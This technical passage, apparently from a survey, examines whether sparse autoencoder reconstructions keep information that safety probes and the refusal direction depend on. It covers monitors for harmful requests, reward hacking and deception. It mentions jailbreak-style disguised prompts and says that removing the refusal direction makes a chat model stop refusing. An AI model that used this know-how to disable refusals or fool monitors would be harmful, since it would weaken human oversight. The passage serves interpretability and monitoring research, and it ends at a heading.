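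Neglect of rare features is only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave every feature the same firing rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200, with an explained variance of about 0.67. All features had equal variance in that test, so BatchTopK must have failed for some other reason. TopK shows the effect of unequal firing rates more clearly, since its recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when the rates varied.

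All features had the same strength distribution, so firing rate alone determined their variance. The test therefore can't show what happens to rare but strong features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial activations, sets frequency and strength separately, so it would allow such a test. According to its documentation, very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

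### Two ways to train on whitened activations

Whitening is a possible remedy. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every component has a variance of 1. Its effect on the error depends on whether the training loss is computed on the whitened or the original activations.

One option is to compute the squared error between the whitened activation and its whitened reconstruction. The ordinary loss is proportional to the average of the directional FVUs weighted by variance share. The whitened loss is their plain sum, FVU(v₁) + … + FVU(v_d), so losing the smallest component costs as much as losing PC1. In the water-filling example, the same budget of about 6.5 bits then gives these results:

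| Variance of the component | FVU, ordinary loss | FVU, whitened loss | FVU, whitened loss with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 5% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.6% | 52% |
| Total | 1.4% | 10.6% | 4.9% |

The whitened loss recovers the smallest component but makes the total error seven times as large. The last column shows the result of adding 1 to each variance before dividing, a common way to limit whitening's effect on very small components.

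The other option is to feed whitened activations to the SAE but undo the whitening before computing the loss. Error then counts equally in every direction of the original activation space, as in ordinary training. Whitening is linear and invertible, so the encoder and decoder weights can include it, and every SAE on whitened activations corresponds to one on the originals. Any difference in the result must come from initialization, optimization, or how the SAE measures and enforces sparsity.

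### Saraswatula and Klindt's experiment

Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, used the second option. Their SAEs encode and decode in whitened space, then convert the reconstruction back to the original units before computing the reconstruction loss. The sparsity penalty is the only loss term that applies in whitened space.

They trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, on 500 million tokens each. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents. With two sparsity levels for TopK and three for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, this gave 8 pairs of TopK SAEs and 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs. Their average scores on SAEBench were:

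| Measure | TopK | TopK, whitened | ReLU | ReLU, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| Top-1 sparse probing | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.176 | 0.271 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.141 | 0.152 | 0.021 | 0.098 |

Top-1 sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that reads only the most useful latent for a concept. The last two measures test whether removing a few latents affects one concept without affecting others. For TopK, neither measure changed significantly.

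The falls in the first two rows are proportionally larger when expressed as error. For TopK, the FVU rose by about a quarter, from 16.3% to 20.6%, and the share of loss not recovered roughly tripled, from 1.0% to 3.2%.

Saraswatula and Klindt explain the results partly by saying that whitening gives equal importance to all directions. That would be true of a whitened loss, but it doesn't fit the loss they describe. They also say that whitening makes the training problem easier, and support this with a simulation in which two sparse sources mix in two dimensions. The sparsest pair of directions matched the true pair only after whitening. But the simulation has no more features than dimensions and scores sparsity without a reconstruction loss. If whitening simply helped the SAEs minimise their loss, explained variance should have gone up.

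The sparsity rule is another possible cause. Suppose the decoder columns have length 1 in whitened space, and a latent moves the activation by c along a component with variance λ. The latent's value is then c/√λ, which is larger for a low-variance component. A TopK SAE would be more likely to keep such a latent, but an L1 penalty would penalize it more. Despite these opposite effects, top-1 probing improved by almost the same amount in both architectures (0.055 and 0.054). This suggests that the cause is something else, perhaps how the encoder learns to detect features.

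Two other results suggest that the encoder matters. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) made the encoder's score depend less on the length of the activation, and the latents matched human-recognizable concepts far more often. Reweighting the loss to equalise the gradients produced little of this improvement. Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead of the decoder in some of their SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with uniformly random encoder directions explained 48% of the variance, but those with directions that leaned toward the high-variance components explained only 11%. On layer 19, the difference was much smaller (56% against 52%). Neither experiment involved whitening, so this is only indirect support.

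The gain in top-1 probing is probably real, but it's unclear how much it means. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated SAEBench's tests on a single Gemma Scope SAE and found that two single-run scores on this measure must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gain of 0.055 exceeds that and is an average over several pairs. However, the fully trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' study scored 0.721 on the same measure, only 0.029 above the best SAEs with frozen random decoder directions. Because learning the directions affects the score so little, the gain is weak evidence that whitening found better ones.

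The large ReLU gains in the last two rows are weaker evidence, because Chanin found that both measures can get worse as an SAE trains and recommends against using either.

None of these scores shows whether the reconstruction preserves low-variance directions. Sparse probing tests the latents rather than the reconstruction, and explained variance gives low-variance directions almost no weight.

### Delisle and Tan's comparison

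Delisle and Tan appear to have used the first option. They whitened the activations, trained TopK SAEs on them with their usual squared-error loss, and undid the whitening before measuring the error. They averaged the results over three training runs:

| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, whitened | FVU outside PC1, standard | FVU outside PC1, whitened | Next-token loss, standard | Next-token loss, whitened |
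|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 0.49% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 4.114 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 0.95% | 22.1% | 21.8% | 3.196 | 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.040% | 0.096% | 32.3% | 19.6% | 2.505 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.40% | 4.91% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 3.042 | 3.041 |

Total error rose with whitening in every model. In Qwen, PC1's share of the squared error also rose, from well under 1% in the standard SAEs to about three quarters in the whitened ones. A whitened loss should have this effect, because it gives little weight to errors along PC1. Even so, the FVU along PC1 was only about 0.07%, and Qwen predicted text better with the whitened SAEs' reconstructions than with the standard ones. Whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% over all tokens, but by only 18% on tokens without extremely large norms.

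In the other three models, the error outside PC1 hardly changed, but whitening may still have redistributed it among the components. In the water-filling example, the FVU outside the largest component is 9.9% with the ordinary loss and 10.6% with the whitened loss, even though the smallest component is lost completely with the former and reconstructed well with the latter.

### Noise and the variance floor

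Saraswatula and Klindt object to their own method on the grounds that some of the directions whitening amplifies may be noise, and the SAE would then waste latents on them. This objection applies mainly to a whitened loss. A model's activations contain no measurement noise in the ordinary sense, so "noise" here must mean variation that encodes nothing useful and that later layers ignore. Low variance alone doesn't show that a direction is noise in this sense, and a probe's use of the direction doesn't rule it out (see "Probe directions that the model does not use").

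GPT-2's next-token loss rose by 0.022 under whitening, although the SAE's reconstruction error outside PC1 fell slightly. The loss may have risen because the SAE used latents to represent components that GPT-2 doesn't use, or because whitening added error along PC1, which GPT-2 does use. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Estimation error adds to the problem. Saraswatula and Klindt estimated the covariance of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations from 32,768 tokens. Even if all components had the same variance and the tokens were independent, random-matrix theory predicts that the variance estimates from a sample of this size would range from about 54% to 160% of the true value. Whitening stretches the underestimated components too much. Both studies limit the stretching by adding a constant ε to each variance before dividing. A component with variance λ ends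 up with variance λ/(λ + ε), which is close to 1 if λ is much larger than ε and close to 0 if it is much smaller.

A high floor can undo most of the whitening. Delisle and Tan set the floor ε to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. PC1 is so dominant in Qwen that this is about 8% of all the variance outside PC1, so at most a dozen of the other 3,583 components can reach it. The rest keep nearly the same variances relative to one another. Whitening Qwen's activations this way mostly shrinks PC1 by a factor of about 100 relative to everything else, which is close to removing it. That would explain why whitening and bypass gave such similar errors outside PC1 (19.6% and 20.2% with 64 coefficients each).

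In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the average component outside PC1 also has less variance than the floor, and in Gemma-2-2B it has only slightly more. The experiment is therefore a fair test of reducing PC1's influence, but a weak test of giving low-variance components equal weight.

### Error component by component

A plot of directional FVU against principal component number would settle much of this, but no published study seems to contain one. It would need only a set of activations and their reconstructions. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) plots each component's variance in an image model, but not its reconstruction error. Its SAEs reconstructed the activations adequately using fewer than 1,000 latents, which the paper takes as a sign that a small subspace may hold most of the variance. Engels and colleagues split the error by whether a linear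 map can predict it, and Delisle and Tan split it only into PC1 and the rest.

Delisle and Tan's comparison with principal components puts an upper limit on the SAE's error across the smaller components as a group. In GPT-2, the components after the 65th held 54.5% of the variance outside PC1, and the SAE left 14.1% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Even if all of the SAE's error lay in those 703 components, their combined FVU would be only 26%. The same calculation gives limits of 53% in Qwen and 34% to 41% in the other seven models. A linear autoencoder with 65 dimensions would lose all of these components, so SAEs clearly do better than the linear theory predicts. But the limit applies to hundreds or thousands of components combined, and the smallest could still be lost completely.

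## Detecting harmful requests from reconstructed activations

If a model represents a concept only in small principal components, a variance figure can't show whether an SAE preserves it, so testing this requires labelled data. In the most direct test, a March 2025 Google DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, separately on a model's own activations and on SAE reconstructions of those activations.

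### The task and the data

The probe classifies whether a user's request has harmful intent. This differs from refusal, because a harmful request is still labeled harmful if the model complies. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing language models, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team also added disguised prompts: harmful requests with extra text meant to get past the model's safeguards, and harmless requests that contain alarming text.

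The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set 1,014. Another 3,850 prompts, from other collections and with kinds of disguise absent from training, were the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, and the probes were most reliable on the residual stream at layer 20. Taking the highest value over all tokens worked best, but using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The researchers think the model gathers information about harmfulness at that token.

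Smith and colleagues also removed some accidental differences between HarmBench and Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only Alpaca contained questions. A probe trained on the raw data could have learned this cue and then failed on other prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the cleaning somewhat disadvantages SAEs in the comparison, since it also helped the ordinary probes.

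### The loss from reconstruction

The study scores its probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the AUC described earlier. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Probes on the original activations scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data. Training on reconstructions instead lowered performance by these amounts, apparently also in AUROC:

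| SAE | Training data | Test data, same sources | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the Gemma Scope SAE, the OOD score is therefore about 0.951. The probe ranks roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 before. The difference could be greater for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. If the scores in each class followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests would catch 98% of harmful ones at an AUROC of 0.999, but only about half at 0.951.

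The OOD loss of 0.048 is too large for chance in the choice of prompts to explain. With 3,850 independent prompts, half of them harmful, an AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.004. Prompts built from the same request aren't independent, so the true standard error is probably higher, but it would have to be several times higher to explain the loss. The gap of 0.009 between the two SAEs is less certain. The researchers suspect that their setup may be very noisy, because many variations in fine-tuning made no clear difference.

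Fine-tuning addressed a specific worry. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had learned from web text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, and so might have missed features specific to chat. The researchers estimate that fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones. In the reconstruction test it closed only about a fifth of the OOD loss. It may have made the concept easier to find among the latents without restoring much of what the reconstruction had lost. (For the effect of training data on a single direction, see "Reconstructing the refusal direction".)

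### Why the loss appears mostly on unfamiliar prompts

Part of the answer is that AUROC saturates. Suppose that a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and that the class means lie D apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take D = 8 on familiar prompts and D = 4.4 on unfamiliar ones, and let the SAE halve both. The AUROC falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.998 on the familiar prompts, and from 0.999 to 0.940 on the unfamiliar ones. These losses, 0.002 and 0.059, are close to the ones in the study. The SAE could therefore do equal damage everywhere and still produce a visible loss only on OOD data, where the classes were closer together to begin with.

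The cues a probe relies on could produce the same pattern. HarmBench differs from Alpaca in many ways, including topic and vocabulary, and a probe will do well on similar prompts if the reconstruction keeps any of these differences. But a probe that relies on alarming vocabulary will fail on harmless prompts that contain it.

The SAE may also reconstruct the OOD prompts worse because their text is unusual. Computing the FVU separately for the two sets of prompts would test this, although even if the two values were similar, the OOD prompts could still have a larger error along the directions that matter for detection.

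### The limits of a refit probe

All of these scores come from probes refit on x̂, so they measure what a classifier can learn from x̂ but not how reconstruction changed activations along the probe direction that worked on x.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the distinction exact for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared weights. Let X be a matrix with one activation in each of its n rows, and let y be a list of labels for them. The predictions of the best ridge probe are K_X y, where

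K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and the damage that reconstruction does to the probe for y is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖². This is zero for every possible set of labels exactly when X̂ is a rotated or reflected copy of X. An extreme case is an SAE that returns −x for every x. If the activations have mean zero, its FVU is 400%. A frozen probe with an AUROC of 0.999 would drop to 0.001, yet every refit probe would do as well as before.

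The opposite error is also possible, because a refit probe can get worse even when the original direction still ranks the examples correctly. Along a principal component with variance s, a ridge probe with penalty λ keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of its unpenalised fit. If s = λ, that fraction is one half, but if the SAE halves the coordinate, the variance falls to a quarter and the fraction drops to one fifth. Shrinkage alone wouldn't change a frozen probe's ranking, but it can make a penalised refit probe rely more on cues that the SAE left at full size.

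Yoo and Skapars (2026) show in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that the choice of direction can matter a lot even without an SAE. They trained probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other deception datasets, where AUROCs ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. Probes trained on the test domains, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Those components therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the test domains, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer well.

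They then trained probes on the role-playing data again, but used labelled examples from each test domain to select between 8 and 15 components on average. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on another. Keeping the same number of highest-variance components did much worse on both. So removing the right directions can help a probe transfer (see also "How much the direction of the error changes the model's output"), but variance is a poor guide to which directions to remove.

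In the DeepMind study, a probe trained on the original activations from the same prompts did transfer, so the reconstruction must have changed something that affects transfer. We can't tell from a refit score alone whether the reconstruction removed the information about intent or only made the probe more likely to learn a direction that transfers less well.

### A frozen probe for reward hacking

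A frozen linear probe makes it possible to see where its own score goes. Since x = x̂ + e, the score splits exactly:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a published probe's score into the part from the SAE reconstruction and the part from the error vector. The probe detects reward hacking in code, meaning solutions that hard-code the answers to the visible tests instead of solving the problem. It reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, and the SAE came from Qwen-Scope. The average score on the original activations was 3.84. The reconstruction contributed 1.00 (26%), and the error vector contributed the other 2.84.

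They also removed the contributions of 50 latents selected for their part in the probe's score. This flipped 32.7% of the predictions made from reconstructions, but only 2.1% of those made from the original activations. An analysis of the latents alone would therefore have explained the probe's behavior on reconstructions, which hardly resembled its behavior on the original activations.

However, shrinking or shifting every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the 74% is not a loss of accuracy. The missing information is the frozen probe's AUROC on the reconstructions, or at least the class means and spreads of w·x̂.

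In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a truth probe on the same model and layer as the DeepMind study, with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16,384 latents. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on the original activations. To show that the SAE was adequate, they report an average cosine of 0.89 between activation and reconstruction and a normalised squared error of 0.21. Both measures combine all directions, so the loss along the truth direction could still be large.

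### Probes on latents answer different questions

Researchers more often train probes on an SAE's latents than on its reconstruction. The two are related by

w·x̂ = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

where zᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Every linear probe on the reconstruction is therefore also a linear probe on all the latents. The reverse is false, because a probe on the latents can give different weights to two latents whose decoder directions are nearly the same. It can also read a latent whose contribution to x̂ is tiny. A probe on all the latents might thus detect a concept that the reconstruction has almost lost, and having many more weights, it might also overfit. A reconstruction has the same number of entries as the original activation, so comparing probes on x and x̂ isolates the effect of removing e.

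The performance of a probe restricted to a few latents also depends on how the SAE arranges the information. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* proves this for a linear autoencoder. Rotating its code, with a matching change to the decoder, doesn't affect the reconstruction or how well a probe on the whole code can perform, but it can ruin a probe that reads one entry. In the DeepMind study, single latents couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they transferred less well to the OOD prompts than the ordinary probe did. Reconstruction error can't explain all of these failures, since probes on the full reconstructions lost at most 0.0013 on the training data.

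Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest study of probes on a few latents, using the 113 datasets described earlier. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes, mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this SAE probe with five methods that used the original activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. To imitate how a practitioner would choose, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and then scored it on test data. The SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. It also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

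Latents did slightly better than raw activations in an earlier comparison of classifiers for prompts about bioweapons, which Anthropic researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. That comparison used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

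Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU version of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024. Newer designs generally reconstruct better at a given sparsity, but their probe scores rose only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. Allowing more latents to be active did improve probing. However, this both lowers reconstruction error and gives the probe more latents to use, so the improvement can't be attributed to the lower error alone.

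*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also finds no improvement when probes use all the latents. The paper fine-tunes an existing SAE for Pythia-160M to reconstruct better. Probes on the new SAE averaged 93.71% accuracy across eight tasks, compared with 93.69% for the original. The difference was at most 0.3 percentage points on any task, about as much as scores vary between training runs of the probe.

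Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that penalises damage to ridge probes. Across three pairs of SAEs, this cut the average damage by about 11% on held-out tokens, while the squared error changed by less than 0.4%. SAEs with nearly equal squared error can therefore preserve different amounts of linearly readable information. However, the average damage was measured over arbitrary labels, most of which correspond to no concept. In a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M tested on 113 labelled tasks, the extra loss term made almost no difference to probes on the full reconstruction or on all the latents, and probes on five latents did slightly worse.

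### Competing explanations

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why probes on a few latents transferred badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few basic concepts. If it does, the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly. Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary. Or the latents may represent spurious cues just as well as the true signal, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the signal. The researchers guess that several of these are true.

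A probe on the full reconstruction x̂ can combine as many latents as it needs, so if their sum is accurate, its OOD loss shouldn't come from the concept being complicated or divided messily among latents. Preserving the cues and the signal equally well can't explain the loss either, because the probe on the original activations had both available and still transferred. The SAE must have damaged the signal more than the cues. Training on squared error could cause this if topic or formatting moved the activation further than intent did.

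A missing direction would fit the results, but the SAE's lack of exposure to prompts like those used to train the probe is probably not the whole problem. The researchers added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data and varied how often they appeared. They also reinitialised some latents, in case the existing ones were already used for other features. Neither change made a significant difference to OOD probing, although noise in the setup could hide a modest gain.

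Kantamneni and colleagues partially tested the effect of spurious cues on three tasks where SAE probes transferred badly. They used a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top-ranked ones. This raised the OOD AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, far less than the drop caused by the change of data. One relevant latent itself transferred badly. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't respond to the phrase at all.

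Selection can also fail even when good latents exist. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. At layer 20, some latents worked well on yes-or-no questions, equations or questions about celebrities, but a search on ordinary reading-comprehension questions didn't select them. Probes on the original activations also transferred unevenly, so the near-perfect transfer in the DeepMind study doesn't hold for every concept.

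Two more AUROCs on the reconstructed OOD prompts would help considerably to distinguish these explanations for harmful intent. The first is for the original probe, kept frozen, and the second is for a probe trained on part of the reconstructed OOD data and tested on the rest.

| Frozen original probe | Probe trained on reconstructed OOD prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.999 | Near 0.999 | The original direction survives, and the refit probe learned a cue that doesn't transfer |
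| Much lower | Near 0.999 | The information survives along other directions |
| Much lower | Much lower | The reconstruction has lost linearly readable information |

In the last case, either the dictionary lacks the direction or the encoder fails to activate the right latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) addresses this distinction by comparing trained encoders with methods that work out a sparse code separately for each activation. Such a method could keep the SAE's decoder and search for the best sparse code for each harmful request. If a probe on the new reconstructions transferred well, the failure would be in the encoder, not the dictionary.

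## Reconstructing the refusal direction

In the DeepMind study, refitting the probes after reconstruction allowed their directions to change. A more direct check is to fix a direction in advance, such as the refusal direction, and see whether the SAE preserves it. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this direction from a chat model's activations makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They computed it as a difference in means, subtracting the average activation over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones, at a token just before the model's reply.

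Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether SAEs preserve this direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They recorded activations at layer 13 of 24 for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed the true direction r. They then passed every activation through an SAE and computed the same difference from the reconstructions:

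r̂ = (mean x̂ over harmful instructions) − (mean x̂ over harmless instructions)

They compared r̂ with r by cosine similarity and by the relative squared error, ‖r − r̂‖²/‖r‖², which also counts a difference in length.

### Web text against chat text

The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, which they describe as web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers put each Pile document into the model's chat format, as if a user had sent it, so both SAEs saw the special tokens that separate turns. On 20 long samples of each kind of text, the SAEs scored as follows:

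| Training data | Test data | Average active latents | Explained variance | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each SAE used more latents on the unfamiliar kind of text and still reconstructed it worse. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution inputs also activated more latents in other L1-trained SAEs and often had larger errors.

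The chat SAE also preserved the refusal direction better, with a higher cosine and a lower relative error. To see which latents were responsible, the researchers wrote the rebuilt direction as a sum of decoder directions:

r̂ = Δz₁ d₁ + Δz₂ d₂ + …

Δzᵢ is the average value of latent i on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. For the k latents with the largest |Δzᵢ|, linear regression found the weights that brought the sum of their directions closest to r. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than one latent from the chat SAE. Because the regression chooses new weights, this result tests the directions in the dictionary and doesn't show how accurately the encoder uses them.

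In the chat SAE, the two latents with the largest positive differences fired at the end of harmful requests. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of an assistant's reply, and the next fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers warn that they inspected these latents only briefly. They reason that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a latent for them would do little to reduce the training loss (see "Low-variance components and training on whitened activations"). An SAE trained only on the instructions from the chat data, without the replies, also reconstructed the direction better than the web-text SAE, although it was trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

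These results don't establish that the web-text SAE reconstructs the refusal direction worse than other directions. On chat text, its FVU is 24.6%, about 1.3 times the chat SAE's 18.8%, so some loss along r would be unsurprising even if the extra error had nothing to do with refusal. Comparing the directional FVU along r with the total FVU on the same prompts would show whether the error is disproportionately large along r. The study also trained only one SAE per dataset, so it can't show how much the results vary between training runs.

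### Training data and training model

The web-text SAE was trained on the chat model's activations, so only its training text was mismatched. To test the effect of a mismatched model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on activations from the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which has had no chat training, using the same two datasets and settings. They then tested how well all four SAEs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction.

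The training text mattered more than the model for reconstructing the refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed it better than the one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The chat-text SAE also had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the web-text SAE.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found a similar ordering for total error in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs on base-model activations from 2 billion tokens of web text, with 65,536 latents and up to 100 active at a time. Switching the test text to chat raised the FVU by about 5 percentage points, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3.

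The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little increase from either change. The researchers attribute this to conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models. That could explain why the base and chat models have similar activations, but it's less clear why it would help an SAE trained on web text reconstruct chat text.

### Error on the tokens that matter

Total error averages over tokens as well as directions, and researchers usually read the refusal direction at one of the special tokens in the chat format. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the error on these tokens separately. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an L1 SAE trained on web text had about 13 times the squared error of one trained on conversations. Unlike Kissane and colleagues, they apparently didn't put the web text into chat format, so part of the gap may come from the special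 tokens being absent from that SAE's training data.

How the training text was divided also affected reconstruction error. SAE training usually joins documents together and cuts them into blocks of equal length, so a conversation can follow unrelated text. Li and colleagues compared this with processing each conversation separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same maximum length for both methods, separate processing reduced the squared error on special tokens by a factor of about 6, but the error on all tokens by a factor of only 1.5. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden most of the improvement at the positions where researchers measure refusal.

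These figures still combine every direction, so they don't show how much of the error lay along the refusal direction. Very large activations may also dominate them, since special tokens often include the first token of a text.

### What the rebuilt direction measures

Since x̂ = x − e, taking averages over the two classes gives

r̂ = r − (ē_harmful − ē_harmless)

where ē is the average error vector in a class. The comparison between r̂ and r therefore depends only on the difference between the two average errors. If the SAE makes the same error on both classes, it cancels. Error that varies randomly from prompt to prompt also mostly disappears, because averaging 64 independent errors divides their standard deviation by 8.

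The cosine can therefore be high even when the SAE reconstructs individual prompts badly. In the first worked example, the coordinate has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Suppose the classes differ along no other direction, and the SAE adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to this coordinate and copies everything else exactly. The directional FVU is 320%, and a frozen probe's accuracy falls from 97.7% to about 69%. But with 64 prompts per class, the noise typically changes the distance between the class averages by only about 0.35 out of 2. The relative squared error is about 3%, and the cosine stays at essentially 1 because the noise changes only the length of r̂.

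A low cosine can be misleading too. Suppose the SAE preserves every coordinate along r but makes an error in a perpendicular direction, and this error differs between the classes enough to give r̂ a perpendicular component as long as r. The cosine falls to 0.71 and the relative squared error is 100%, but a frozen probe that uses only the coordinate along r would work exactly as before.

Looking at pairs individually can reveal some of what the 64-pair average hides. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the mean difference. If these cosines were much lower for reconstructions than for original activations, the SAE would be adding variation between pairs.

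Engels and colleagues found that a linear map of the activation could predict part of the SAE error. Averaging doesn't remove this part. If e = Ax + c + n, where A is a fixed matrix, c is a constant and n averages to zero in each class, then r̂ = r − Ar. Training data seems to affect this part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs left less error, and a linear map predicted a smaller share of it. The same might hold for chat SAEs and refusal, but the clinical comparison didn't test that.

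### Mean differences and probe directions

Even without noise, preserving the difference in means is often easier than preserving the best probe direction. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ_c, the best linear classifier has the direction

w = Σ_c⁻¹ r

This divides the part of r along each principal component of Σ_c by the within-class variance along that component. A component with a small difference in means can therefore have a large weight in the probe if it varies little within each class.

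Suppose the class means are 10 apart along one component and 3 apart along another, and the standard deviations within each class are 10 and 1. A probe that uses both components has an AUC of 0.987. If the SAE replaces the second component with its mean, the reconstructed difference in means still has a cosine of 0.96 with the true one, and its relative squared error is only 8%. But a probe on the remaining component can reach an AUC of at most 0.760. The pressure on an SAE to neglect small components can therefore remove information that separates the classes without causing a large error in either the total reconstruction or the difference in means.

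The difference in means and the probe direction can be far apart in real models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared activations from Qwen3-1.7B just before it declined to answer a factual question or gave a wrong answer. The two directions were 63° apart (cosine 0.45). The difference in means lay almost entirely within the two largest principal components, but the probe direction did not. These refusals came from missing knowledge rather than harmful content, so the angle may differ for the refusal direction that Kissane and colleagues studied.

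The refusal direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed difference-in-means directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety-related refusals were closer to one another. An SAE that preserves the refusal direction from one set of prompts might therefore damage one computed from another.

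### Building the direction from a few latents

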